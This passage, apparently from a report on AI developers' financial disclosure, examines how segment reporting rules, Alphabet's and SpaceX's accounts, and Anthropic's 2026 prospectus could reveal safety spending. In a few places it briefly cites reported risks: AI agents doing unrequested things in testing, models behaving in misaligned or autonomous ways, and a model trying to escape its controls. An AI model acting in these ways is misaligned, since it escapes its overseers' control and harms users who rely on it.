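A common objection to finer research disclosure is that it helps competitors. The risk depends heavily on how detailed and recent the figures are. If the invented developer reported its testing costs every quarter, rivals could infer from a sudden rise that it was about to release a model. Figures for individual research projects could reveal which ideas it thought most promising. Rivals would learn much less from an annual safety total. They would know that $500 million of the $5 billion research expense went on safety,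 but nothing about the methods used in the safety work or the other research.

The objection is more serious when competitors do not have to publish the same information. A private developer could study a listed rival's accounts and disclose nothing in return. Some public companies asked FASB to apply the new standard to private companies because their competitors were private. FASB still exempted private companies, partly because most of its research on costs concerned public companies. Some board members were open to reconsidering the exemption.

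Nobody had reliably estimated the costs or benefits of the new standard before FASB adopted it, and FASB acknowledged that it had no objective way to measure them. It relied instead on outreach to investors and companies, 80 comment letters and a public discussion with 25 outside participants. Companies that expect a rule to hurt them have reason to exaggerate the harm, so their objections are weak evidence of its size.

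The objection that disclosure would help competitors is persuasive against quarterly figures for individual projects, but much weaker against a single annual safety total, published after the year ends with an explanation of what the developer counted.

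## Segment reporting and whether safety could be shown separately

The total research expense covers a whole company, but segment reporting rules require listed companies to split their results into parts. These parts largely follow how the company's top decision-maker divides the business, which accountants call the management approach. If the chief executive of an AI developer ran safety as a separate business, or regularly looked at what it cost, the rules might require the company to disclose that cost to investors.

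US companies follow ASC 280, which dates from 1997, and companies that use the international rules follow IFRS 8, which is closely modelled on it. Both rely on the view of the chief operating decision maker, the person or group that allocates resources among the parts of a company and judges their performance. *Operating segments*, the Australian Accounting Standards Board's version of IFRS 8, explains that the term identifies a function, not necessarily a manager with a particular title. The role usually belongs to the chief executive, but a committee can also fill it.

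### Testing a safety department

Deloitte's *IFRS 8*, a summary of the international standard, lists three conditions that a part of a company must meet to be an operating segment:

1. It engages in business activities from which it may earn revenue and incur expenses, including dealings with other parts of the same company.
2. The chief operating decision maker regularly reviews its operating results to allocate resources to it and assess its performance.
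3. Separate financial information is available for it.

A safety department could meet the second and third conditions without much trouble if the developer gave it a budget and recorded its costs separately, and the chief executive reviewed them every month. The first condition is the obstacle because, under the Australian text, a head office or functional department that earns no revenue, or only incidental revenue, is not an operating segment. A team that studies why its employer's models deceive people, for example, has no product or service to sell. The exception for start-up operations that have yet to earn revenue would not help a department that never expects to earn any.

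A developer could change this by selling safety tools to other companies. It could also charge its own product teams for each test, because internal sales count as revenue. An auditor would probably ask whether the company managed the department as a business or had set up the charges only on paper.

If the department did qualify, the company would next have to consider whether to combine it with another segment. IFRS 8 allows this only if the two have similar economic characteristics and are alike in their products, production processes, customers, distribution methods and, where relevant, regulatory environment. A business that sold monitoring software would differ from one that sold a chatbot at least in its products, so the developer would struggle to justify combining them.

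The remaining test is size. A company must report a segment separately if the segment's revenue, including internal sales, or its assets reach 10% of the combined total for all segments. It must also do so if the segment's profit or loss reaches 10% of the combined profits of its profitable segments or the combined losses of its loss-making ones, whichever is larger.

The invented developer from the previous section has $10 billion of expenses, including $750 million of safety costs. Suppose it also has $12 billion of revenue, including $60 million that its safety department earns by selling monitoring software, and that the company does not regard those sales as incidental. The department brings in only 0.5% of revenue, far below the revenue threshold. But it loses $690 million, well above the loss threshold of $269 million, which is 10% of the $2.69 billion profit made by the rest of the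 company. A large developer's safety work is therefore big enough to be a reportable segment, but without sales like these it earns no revenue and so does not qualify.

Finally, the company must reconcile the segments' combined results with its own totals, and identify and describe each significant item in the difference. The reconciliation includes costs that belong to no segment, such as those of many head-office departments. A developer could show its safety department's costs as a separate item, but it could also include them in a single amount for central costs.

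### Disclosing safety as a segment expense

A second route opened with companies' accounts for 2024. PwC notes that investors had asked several times for more detailed segment information. FASB responded with ASU 2023-07, *Segment Reporting (Topic 280)* (2023). The new standard requires a company to disclose, for each reportable segment, the significant expenses that it regularly provides to its chief operating decision maker and includes in the segment's reported profit or loss.

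Safety fits this rule much better than it fits the definition of a segment, because an expense does not have to earn revenue. The rule also applies to companies with only one reportable segment, as EY's *FASB requires public entities to disclose significant segment expenses* (2023) explains. A developer that sells little besides access to its models may well have only one, which is one reason to read the segment note in Anthropic's prospectus.

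To qualify, safety cost would have to be significant, though FASB set no percentage for judging this. The company would also have to provide the amount regularly to the chief operating decision maker, for example in a monthly report. An amount that the decision maker could easily compute from such a report counts too. If a chief executive received the cost of research compute and safety's share of it every month, the company could not avoid disclosure merely by not multiplying the two. Anthropic's 6% estimate would be such a share if the company produced it regularly, although Anthropic could argue that differences in chip prices made the calculation less than easy.

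The third condition is that the segment's reported profit or loss includes the cost. Many companies judge their segments by adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax, depreciation and other items the company chooses to exclude, often employees' share awards. A developer using it would leave out the depreciation on chips used by its safety researchers, which was $70 million for the invented developer, and perhaps part of the researchers' pay. A company with one segment has less freedom to exclude costs. According to Deloitte's *FASB Issues Final Standard on Improvements to Reportable Segment Disclosures*, the SEC said in 2023 that it would expect such a company, if managed as a whole, to use consolidated net income. Net income is calculated after all expenses, so it would reflect every safety cost. Companies may report additional measures of segment profit, but the SEC encouraged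 those planning to use measures outside US GAAP to contact it first.

After disclosing its significant expenses, a company reports the remainder as "other segment items". It must describe what these items consist of but need not give an amount for each.

The invented developer's segment note could take three forms, depending on what information its chief executive receives and what the company considers significant. The amounts are in millions of dollars and leave out interest and tax.

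| Line in the segment note | Chief executive receives a safety total; company calls it significant | Chief executive receives a safety total; company calls it insignificant | Chief executive receives no safety total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Cost of revenue | 3,800 | 3,800 | 4,000 |
| Research and development | 4,500 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| Safety | 750 | Not shown | Not shown |
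| Marketing | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Other segment items | 350 | 1,100 | 400 |
| Segment profit | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The company spends the same amount on safety in all three cases. The middle column would be hard to defend because it treats $600 million of marketing as significant and $750 million of safety as insignificant. An auditor who had seen the chief executive's monthly report would notice the inconsistency. The last column doesn't have this problem because no report covered by the rule includes a safety total.

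IFRS 8 has no equivalent of this rule, but it requires companies to disclose certain items for each segment, including depreciation and material items of income and expense. In 2024 the IFRS Interpretations Committee concluded that companies must disclose these items if they are included in the segment profit that the decision-maker reviews, even if the decision-maker never receives them separately. A developer that followed IFRS therefore could not omit its safety cost just because its chief executive's report didn't show it separately, though it could still argue that the cost was not a material item.

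### How Alphabet reports its shared AI research

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports three segments: Google Services, which includes search, advertising and YouTube; Google Cloud; and Other Bets, which combines smaller businesses such as the driverless car company Waymo. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is the chief operating decision maker and compares each segment's operating income with the annual plan.

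None of the three segments includes the cost of developing Alphabet's general AI models. In its report for the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet (2026) puts "certain AI-focused shared research and development activities" under "Alphabet-level activities", together with philanthropy, some central finance and legal costs, and certain fines. The AI costs include the pay of the staff who develop the models and their use of Alphabet's computing infrastructure. The costs of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, belong under this heading, although Alphabet does not name the laboratory in the segment note. DeepMind was part of Other Bets until the end of 2022, when Alphabet moved it to corporate costs, explaining that the laboratory was working more closely with the rest of the company.

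| Second quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating income or loss | Expenses broken down in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Services | $94.5bn | $39.5bn | Employee compensation, $12.3bn; other, $42.7bn |
| Google Cloud | $24.8bn | $8.8bn | Employee compensation, $6.9bn; other, $9.0bn |
| Other Bets | $0.4bn | –$1.8bn | None |
| Alphabet-level activities | $0.1bn, from currency hedging | –$5.8bn | None |

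The loss from Alphabet-level activities was $3.4 billion in the same quarter a year earlier. Alphabet's segment note for 2025, *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*, reports a full-year loss of $16.8 billion, up from $10.5 billion in 2024. Most of the increase may have come from AI models, but readers cannot confirm this because a large fine or redundancies would also raise the loss.

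Alphabet's treatment exposes a gap in ASU 2023-07. The standard requires companies to disclose the significant expenses of reportable segments, but Alphabet-level activities are not a segment. Even if Pichai received a monthly report on Google DeepMind's safety spending, the segment expense rule would not require Alphabet to publish the amount. Alphabet would still have to describe significant items in the reconciliation, but it meets that general duty by listing the kinds of cost involved.

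Alphabet has a reasonable case for reporting the costs this way. The same models support its search engine, its cloud business and its other products, so any division of their cost among the segments would be partly arbitrary. Keeping the cost separate also avoids reducing a segment's profit by an amount its managers do not control. But the costs of the laboratory that does much of the company's frontier safety work then appear in the part of the accounts with the least detail.

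For its two large segments, Alphabet discloses only employee compensation separately and combines all remaining expenses as "other". For Google Services, that amount includes payments to companies that distribute Google's search engine, YouTube content costs, computing costs and legal charges. In the second quarter it also included $1.5 billion in damages that a Swedish court had awarded to a price-comparison company. Readers know about the damages only because Alphabet describes them elsewhere in the report. The same amount of spending on a safety programme could be included in "other" without anyone outside the company knowing.

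Alphabet might also find it hard to say which costs are for safety. In Alphabet's investor call on AI responsibility, a speaker said that "everybody at Google is working on Responsible AI", and described a team that tests models with Google DeepMind, works with product teams before each launch and monitors the products afterwards. If everybody is literally working on it, the cost of responsible AI includes part of nearly every salary at the company, and Alphabet would have to decide how much of each salary to count before it could report the total.

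Alphabet does discuss AI risks in words. According to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), Alphabet's third-quarter report, dated 28 October 2026, includes a warning that the company's AI agents have sometimes done things in testing that nobody asked them to do. An investor reading the warning might well want to know how much Alphabet spends to prevent such behaviour, and whether the amount is rising.

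### How SpaceX reports xAI

SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, early in 2026 and offered its shares to the public a few months later. It reports three segments: Space, Connectivity and AI. According to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026), the AI segment had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, compared with $11.4 billion for Connectivity, which is mainly the Starlink satellite internet service.

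The segment's revenue then grew quickly, from $818 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $2.56 billion in the second. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reported the first-quarter figure from the prospectus, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the second-quarter figure. New contracts to supply other companies with computing capacity brought in $1.6 billion of the second-quarter revenue. The segment made an operating loss of $1.26 billion that quarter, so its expenses were about $3.8 billion.

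SpaceX's accounts are a better starting point than Alphabet's for an outsider looking for safety costs, because AI is a reportable segment at SpaceX and the segment expense rule applies to it. SpaceX would have to disclose the cost of safety work at xAI if it regularly gave that figure to its chief operating decision maker, included it in the segment's profit or loss and considered it significant.

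The segment still combines very different businesses: xAI, the social network X, and now a large business that rents out computing capacity. A line for safety could therefore include the cost of moderating posts on X, which has little to do with whether Grok behaves safely. Safety's share of the segment's expenses would also fall whenever SpaceX rented out more computing capacity, even if xAI's work had not changed.

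The choice of profit measure also affects how much of a safety cost would be reported. The AI segment's adjusted EBITDA was $1.15 billion in the second quarter. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time it had been positive, and credited the new computing contracts. Adjusted EBITDA was $2.4 billion higher than the segment's operating result, so it leaves out well over half of the $3.8 billion of expenses. If safety researchers worked on chips that SpaceX owned, a safety cost calculated on the same basis could leave out most of the cost of their computing.

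SpaceX has shown that it can report research spending by purpose. Via Satellite found in SpaceX's prospectus that the company spent $3 billion in 2025 on developing Starship, its next-generation rocket, when its Space segment had revenue of $4 billion. Starship's costs are easier to separate than those of safety, because engineers who build a rocket seldom build something else at the same time. Starship is also central to SpaceX's offer to investors, who would have asked about the amount if the company had left it out. Investors in AI developers have not yet pressed for a safety figure in the same way.

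### How a company could avoid disclosure

A developer that did not want to publish its safety cost could avoid it in several ways, most of them legal. The simplest is to stop giving the chief operating decision maker a safety total. The head of research could keep the detailed figures and send the chief executive a single amount for all research. The company could also send the total to a safety committee of the board, as long as the committee was not itself that decision maker.

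A company might be able to avoid disclosing the figure by changing how often its chief executive receives it. FASB did not say how often counts as "regularly." A quarterly report clearly qualifies, but a company could argue that a figure its chief executive requested once, before a difficult product launch, does not.

A developer could also keep the safety total in the chief executive's report and include it in "other segment items". This is riskier, because the developer would have to explain to its auditor why the amount was insignificant. That argument is plausible for $20 million of safety costs in a segment with $10 billion of expenses, but much weaker for $750 million.

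Moving the cost out of the segments, as Alphabet does with its shared AI research, takes more effort because it changes the segments' reported profits. Alphabet's reasons appear to have been organisational, and there is no sign that it wanted to hide safety costs. Another company could use the same structure to hide them.

The company's auditor and the SEC limit all of these methods. The auditor has to compare the segment note in the annual accounts with what the decision-maker receives. According to BDO's *Segment Reporting Under ASC 280*, which stresses how much judgement the rules require, the SEC's staff have paid close attention to segment disclosures since 1997. The staff can ask a company for copies of its internal reports, and a company that removed a line from those reports shortly before listing its shares would have to explain the timing. But neither the auditor nor the SEC can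 require a company to give its chief executive a figure it has chosen not to prepare.

### Whether this is the easiest route to a safety figure

Segment expense disclosure is arguably the easiest existing route. It needs no new law or accounting standard, and it already applies to every US public company that reports segments. It would produce a dollar amount that the company would update every quarter and an auditor would check once a year. It also avoids the objection about companies' systems that defeated a breakdown by purpose, because it requires only figures that the company already prepares for its own management.

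The reporting company controls whether separate disclosure is required, because it decides what goes into the internal report and what counts as safety. The auditor mainly checks that the published amount agrees with the internal one. If a developer's internal reports counted half the cost of every training run as safety spending, its segment note could properly do the same.

The rule may also discourage good management. A chief executive ought to know what the company spends on safety and whether the amount is falling. If receiving that figure regularly means publishing it, lawyers may advise the company not to prepare it, which would leave its managers knowing less about its safety work. Alphabet, with nearly $120 billion of quarterly revenue, discloses only one named category of expense for each of two segments. This does not prove that companies avoid preparing such figures, but it shows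 how little disclosure the rule can produce.

The reply is persuasive for a developer that wants to keep its safety cost private. It matters less for one that already uses cost figures to manage safety, since that company would have to manage itself less well to avoid disclosure. The reply also suggests how outsiders could press for disclosure. A board could require the chief executive to review safety costs every quarter, and a lender or large shareholder could request the same. A legislature could require it of every frontier developer without changing the accounting rules. ASU 2023-07 would require a US-listed developer to publish the figure once its chief executive regularly received it, provided it was significant and included in a segment's reported profit or loss.

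## What Anthropic's 2026 prospectus disclosed about safety

Anthropic did not have to publish its accounts while it was a private company, and until October 2026 outsiders learned about its finances mainly from leaks and its own announcements. To sell shares to the public, it had to publish a prospectus that included its accounts and described its business and risks, and it was legally liable for false statements. The prospectus shows what a developer tells investors about safety when it must follow securities law and wants them to buy its shares.

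Anthropic disclosed a lot about its computing costs, including an estimate of how much of its compute served customers. The safety passages that drew the most comment were warnings about what might go wrong.

### What Form S-1 requires

A company offering shares to the US public for the first time normally registers them with the SEC on Form S-1. Most of the form is the prospectus, and a developer could report safety costs in at least four parts of it.

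| Part of the prospectus | What the company must provide | How safety costs could appear |
|---|---|---|
| Financial statements | Audited results, normally for three years, and more recent interim figures that can be unaudited | Within the research total, or as an expense in the segment note |
| Management's discussion (MD&A) | An explanation of the results and of what changed them | As a reason why expenses rose or fell |
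| Business description | Products, competition, regulation and staff | As a number of safety staff, if managers use one to run the business and it is material |
| Risk factors | The main things that make the shares a risky investment | As a possible future cost, usually without an amount |

The company must also say how it plans to use the money it raises. A developer could promise to spend part of it on safety, but companies usually describe such plans in very general terms.

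None of these requirements mentions AI safety, so whether a company must disclose safety information usually depends on whether it is material. The SEC's staff read the filing and send the company questions, and the company amends it until the SEC allows the sale. This review is not an endorsement, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate.

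### From confidential draft to trading

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC. A company that does this can answer the SEC staff's questions before competitors see its figures, and can abandon the offering without publishing them. It must file publicly at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares.

Figures from the confidential draft had surfaced by 21 October, when the newsletter writer Michael Parekh discussed them in *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill* (2026). Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October. Rijo noted in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026) that the filing left blank the price range, the number of shares and the total of Anthropic's computing commitments. The interim accounts ran to the end of June.

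A first amendment followed on 2 November. It added unaudited third-quarter accounts, the missing total and new wording about Anthropic's safety policy, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The price range was still blank. Anthropic offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November.

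Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. They sold for $83 in the offering and opened at $111.50, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering.

The amendments help readers track what a developer says about safety. The SEC keeps every public version on its website, so readers can compare two versions to see which sentences the company changed between them. A company that edits a blog post may leave no such record.

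### The costs that became public

*Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports Anthropic's main expenses for the first half of 2026. The last column below shows which safety costs each line would probably contain.

| Expense, January to June 2026 | Amount | Safety costs it would probably contain |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure | $8.95bn | Safety experiments, testing, filters on customer traffic |
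| Personnel | $3.15bn | Pay of safety researchers and governance staff |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | $3.17bn | Little or nothing |
| Everything else (the remainder) | about $1.7bn | Perhaps fees to outside evaluators and some security |
| Total | about $17.0bn | |

Computing and personnel classify expenses by nature, while sales and marketing classifies them by function. This mixture helps investors see what drives Anthropic's expenses, especially computing, which cost $2.33 billion a year earlier. But it makes safety costs hard to find, because the cost of a single safety experiment would be split between computing and personnel.

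The most helpful disclosure for estimating safety costs is the breakdown of compute spending by use. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the first-half compute bill went to research and development, and that Anthropic estimated less than a third went to serving customers. Research compute therefore cost at least $4.5 billion in six months, and about $6 billion or more if everything that did not serve customers was research. If safety had taken 6% of research compute throughout, as Anthropic estimated for one week in July, safety research would have cost at least $270 million in compute, plus researchers' pay.

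Anthropic uses the same pool of chips for customers and research, so it had to allocate a shared cost by purpose to produce this estimate. It did so in a prospectus, which exposes it to lawsuits if the numbers are misleading. That weakens the argument that allocating costs by purpose is too subjective for a securities filing.

Separating the cost of safety research from that of other research would be harder than identifying the cost of answering customers' questions, because a single training run can be a joint cost of both kinds of research.

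Investors also had a much stronger reason to want the split they got than to want a safety total. Anthropic spent under $3 billion, less than a third of the $8.95 billion, on compute for customers who brought in $16.3 billion. Investors can compare those two numbers to judge whether the product pays for itself. A safety total would not help with that calculation, so a company that aimed only to answer investors' usual questions could easily leave it out.

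### What Anthropic considered worth explaining

In its third-quarter figures, Anthropic gave amounts only for very large items. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third. An operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blamed $5.0 billion of compute bought at short notice and high prices, and a $2.0 billion charge for matching its employees' donations to charity.

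Some of the donated money may reach charities that work on AI safety. That money still would not count as a safety cost in the sense used here, because Anthropic does not spend it on making its own systems less likely to cause harm.

Anthropic also told investors that price cuts and discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, so it evidently considers an amount of that size large enough to discuss. Its safety costs may well have been as large or larger. By the rough estimates given earlier, it spent $330 million to $440 million on compute for safety research in the third quarter, and pay and the misuse filters would add to that.

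But MD&A is mostly about change. The price cuts were new and helped explain why revenue had not grown faster. A safety budget that grew steadily along with everything else would not help explain the quarter's results, however large it was. It would become worth mentioning if the company doubled or halved it.

The segment note is a more promising source of a regular figure for safety spending, because it shows significant expenses that the top decision-maker regularly sees. If the note used the same categories as the table above, that would suggest management runs the company by tracking compute, pay and selling costs. Investors could ask why safety was not among them.

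### Computing commitments and the cost of delay

The largest number in the filing is the total of Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, which Rijo puts at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The commitment to Google's cloud business grew from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the October filing and the first amendment. *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026) describes the names of Anthropic's computing suppliers and the amount promised to each as the main new information, since much of the other headline data had already leaked.

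A promise to buy computing capacity does not commit Anthropic to any particular use of it. The company could give safety researchers a tenth of the new chips or none, and the total purchase would be the same.

The commitments do affect the cost of caution. Franzen points out that infrastructure contracts can oblige Anthropic to pay for years, even for capacity it does not use, while much of its revenue comes from customers who have made no long-term commitment. Usage-based sales made up 80% of revenue in the first half. If Anthropic held back a model and customers moved to a competitor, the revenue would fall within weeks, but Anthropic would still owe most of the computing bill.

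Anthropic's third-quarter accounts show revenue of $17.0 billion, or about $5.7 billion a month. A delay that reduced one month's revenue by 10% would cost about $570 million, roughly as much as the quarter's operating loss. A safety-spending line would not include this lost revenue.

### How Anthropic wrote about safety

On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic presents safety as part of its identity, describing its legal form as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a stated public purpose. That purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

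Safety also helps Anthropic sell to businesses. Franzen describes Anthropic's plan for Claude to work independently on weeks-long assignments, eventually with millions of copies running at once. More than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million in the year to September. A bank will not let an AI agent into its systems unless it trusts the agent to behave, so work that makes Claude more dependable can bring in revenue. Such work is a joint cost of safety and product development, and a developer that counted all of it as safety spending would include part of its product budget.

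Elsewhere in the filing, safety appears as a limit on growth. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a framework for deciding which precautions its models need as they become more capable. In the filing's first amendment, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Rijo explains that crossing this threshold would trigger extra safety rules. An investor would reasonably expect those rules to raise costs, slow releases or both.

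The warning is awkward because Anthropic is also counting on that acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, identifies Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and reports the company's claim that it will lose to rivals if it does not succeed. The progress that investors are paying for would therefore also bring the stricter precautions into force. An estimate of what those precautions cost would help investors judge how serious the conflict is.

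Most of the remaining discussion is about legal trouble. One of the filing's 18 summary risks is that Anthropic's models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". The company cautions that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with AI agents, and that courts have not settled when an agent's actions bind the business using it. In October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded information about matters including product safety and security. Franzen notes that the demand does not establish wrongdoing.

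Some of these passages reveal safety costs that a spending total could miss. In some of its agreements with outside evaluators, Anthropic accepts unlimited liability for certain third-party claims, so the evaluators' fees understate what testing might cost. This liability would cost little or nothing in a year without claims, but a single large claim could exceed all the fees Anthropic had ever paid. Accountants would normally record a loss from such a claim only once it was probable and they could estimate the amount.

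Anthropic warned that "no single insurer" might be able to cover an AI catastrophe (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO*). If insurance fell short, shareholders would lose up to the value of their shares, and victims would bear whatever the company could not pay.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation". A figure for safety spending could be used the same way. A lawyer for someone harmed by a model could tell a jury that the company had predicted catastrophe and then spent only a small share of its budget on preventing it. This gives developers a reason to keep the figure private, although a company that spent generously could use it in its defence.

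### Whether Anthropic played down its willingness to pay for safety

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to bear real costs for safety. In this reading, the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most problems with controlling its models as ordinary ones, because it wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

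Mowshowitz criticizes how Anthropic described itself to prospective shareholders, most of whom would prefer a company that does not give up profits. His criticism could hold even if Anthropic spends heavily on safety. If Anthropic would sacrifice more profit than it indicated, some buyers have paid for profits that management does not intend to pursue.

The cover of the prospectus is some evidence against this reading, because no careful buyer who read it could assume that Anthropic would always put shareholders first. It discloses that the directors must weigh other interests against profit. It also discloses that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake, generally chooses a majority of the board, and that the co-founders together control 50.1% of most other shareholder votes.

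However, such statements do not specify how much profit the company would give up, and the specific commitments that Mowshowitz lists are cheap. Anthropic will let independent evaluators work inside the company, which costs it some fees and staff time. Slowing development could cost it billions, and Anthropic will not do this alone because it thinks that slowing down would only work if the whole industry did the same. The prospectus keeps to the position Amodei had argued publicly in September, but it gives investors little reason to expect the company to give up much profit.

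Mowshowitz's reading is plausible but hard to test, because a reader has to judge willingness to pay from the tone of a legal document. Anthropic's revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. With safety spending figures for the same periods, readers could check whether that spending had kept up. Several of the ten main points Mowshowitz took from the filing include dollar amounts, but none of those amounts is for safety spending.

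The board could ask for a figure for safety costs. Directors chosen by the trust could insist that the chief executive review safety costs regularly, which could bring those costs under the segment expense rule. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust would do this. He describes it as a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and adds that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

### Chakravorti's proposal for a Public Risk Statement

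Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that the filing treats AI's risks only as possible costs to Anthropic. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) observes that about 30% of the filing is about risk, including catastrophes, lost jobs, rogue agents and the concentration of power. The filing mentions harm to other people only where it might lead to a lawsuit, a new law or lost sales.

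Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the costs its products could impose on everyone else. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic already has to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects, but in Chakravorti's view its disclosures describe effort rather than results. The statement could start from a 103-entry register of AI harms that Chakravorti has compiled with the charity Oxfam, which records who bore the costs and whether any remedy was ready.

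The clearest example concerns oversight of AI at work. Anthropic's prospectus mentions excessive reliance on AI once and never mentions that people may lose skills they stop using. A Public Risk Statement would have to disclose who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Part of this is cost information, because people must be paid for the time they spend checking.

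The obvious reply is that a prospectus exists to inform investors. Chakravorti accepts this, and traces the modern prospectus to the railway manias, after which investors needed to be told what could go wrong for them. Anthropic described the risks to its investors at great length, in a document of 240,000 words. Adding every harm that AI might do to anyone would make it even longer and bury the risks that shareholders need to find.

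Some of Chakravorti's examples would also be out of place in any document about Anthropic because they did not involve its products. In the Netherlands, a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged people, and in Kenya, workers labelled disturbing material for OpenAI. A company's public statement would have to focus on harms that its own models cause or could cause, or it would become a general report on the industry.

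The reply successfully defends the prospectus, but it is not an argument against a separate document for a different audience. Chakravorti also argues that costs to the public can eventually fall on shareholders, for example through compensation. Where that is likely and the sums are large, the investor test of materiality already covers those costs. It does not cover harms that the company will probably never have to pay for, and investors have little financial reason to ask about them. Covering those harms would require a rule that counts effects on the public in their own right, as the EU's double materiality test does.

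A prospectus or a Public Risk Statement could include a line for safety spending. Investors could use it to see what the company pays to avoid the risks it lists, and the public could compare that spending with the harms. But a voluntary Public Risk Statement would have the same weaknesses as Anthropic's 6% estimate.

### OpenAI's listing plans

OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, has not followed it onto the stock market as quickly as expected. In June 2026 observers expected both companies to list before the end of the year, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*, and OpenAI was rumoured to have filed a confidential draft or to be about to. By July it was reported to have postponed its listing until 2027, as Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) mention in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, and in late October Parekh still expected it to list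 in 2027. Some of OpenAI's figures are public anyway, because the journalist Ed Zitron obtained its audited accounts for 2025 and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. They show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, with close to half of the costs paid to Microsoft. Because the accounts were audited, they are better evidence than most leaks. But OpenAI did not publish them for investors with an explanation of what had changed and a list of risks, and outsiders may not see its 2026 accounts before it files a prospectus unless those are leaked too.

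## How a stock market listing changes later safety disclosure

Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026). Anthropic needed its prospectus only to sell shares, but it must keep reporting to investors for as long as the shares stay listed. None of these continuing duties mentions safety spending, but they determine how often investors see new figures, who tests them and who is liable if a figure is false.

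### Reports after a listing

Besides the annual report, US listed companies file three quarterly reports a year with the SEC on Form 10-Q. These contain shorter, unaudited accounts and update the MD&A. Companies also file a current report on Form 8-K, usually within four business days of certain events, such as a change of auditor, the departure of a chief executive or a material cybersecurity incident.

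The list of events affects which safety problems investors hear about quickly. If thieves copied a developer's most valuable model, the developer would have to report the theft within four business days of deciding that it was material. If the developer dissolved its safety team, or found in testing that a model had tried to escape its controls, nothing on the list would clearly apply. The developer could report the event voluntarily or wait for its next quarterly report, where it would have to mention the event only if it was material.

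Filing deadlines depend on a company's size and how long it has been listed, and they are tightest for large accelerated filers. According to the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a company can join this category only after it has been reporting for at least 12 months and if its public float, the value of shares held by people other than insiders, is at least $700 million. Anthropic sold more than a hundred times that amount in its offering, so it has only the 12-month requirement left to meet. Until then, it has 90 days to file an annual report and 45 days to file a quarterly one, the limits that the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) lists for companies outside the accelerated categories.

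Under the current rules, Anthropic's timetable would look like this.

| Report | Due | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report for 2026 | 31 March 2027 | First audited accounts since the listing, without a report on internal controls |
| Quarterly reports for 2027 | Mid-May, mid-August and mid-November 2027 | Regular interim accounts, including the segment note |
| Annual report for 2027 | 29 February 2028 | First reports on internal controls, by management and by the auditor; first breakdown of expenses by type |
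| Quarterly reports for 2028 | 40 days after each quarter | Shorter deadline |

### Reports on internal controls

Internal controls over financial reporting are the procedures a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. For example, one employee might approve a bill for rented chips and another might compare it with the hours used. Managers must assess every year whether these controls work. At larger companies, the auditor must also test the controls and report on management's assessment, a process the SEC calls attestation.

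Newly listed companies are exempt from both reports for a year. An accountant quoted by Thomson Reuters expected very large new listings, including Anthropic's, to need the auditor's report by their second annual filing.

An auditor's attestation would help with a safety-spending line in the accounts, because the amount would depend on payroll and computing records the auditor had examined. It would help much less with a percentage on a website. Managers must maintain separate "disclosure controls" over everything the company files with the SEC, but the auditor does not report on those.

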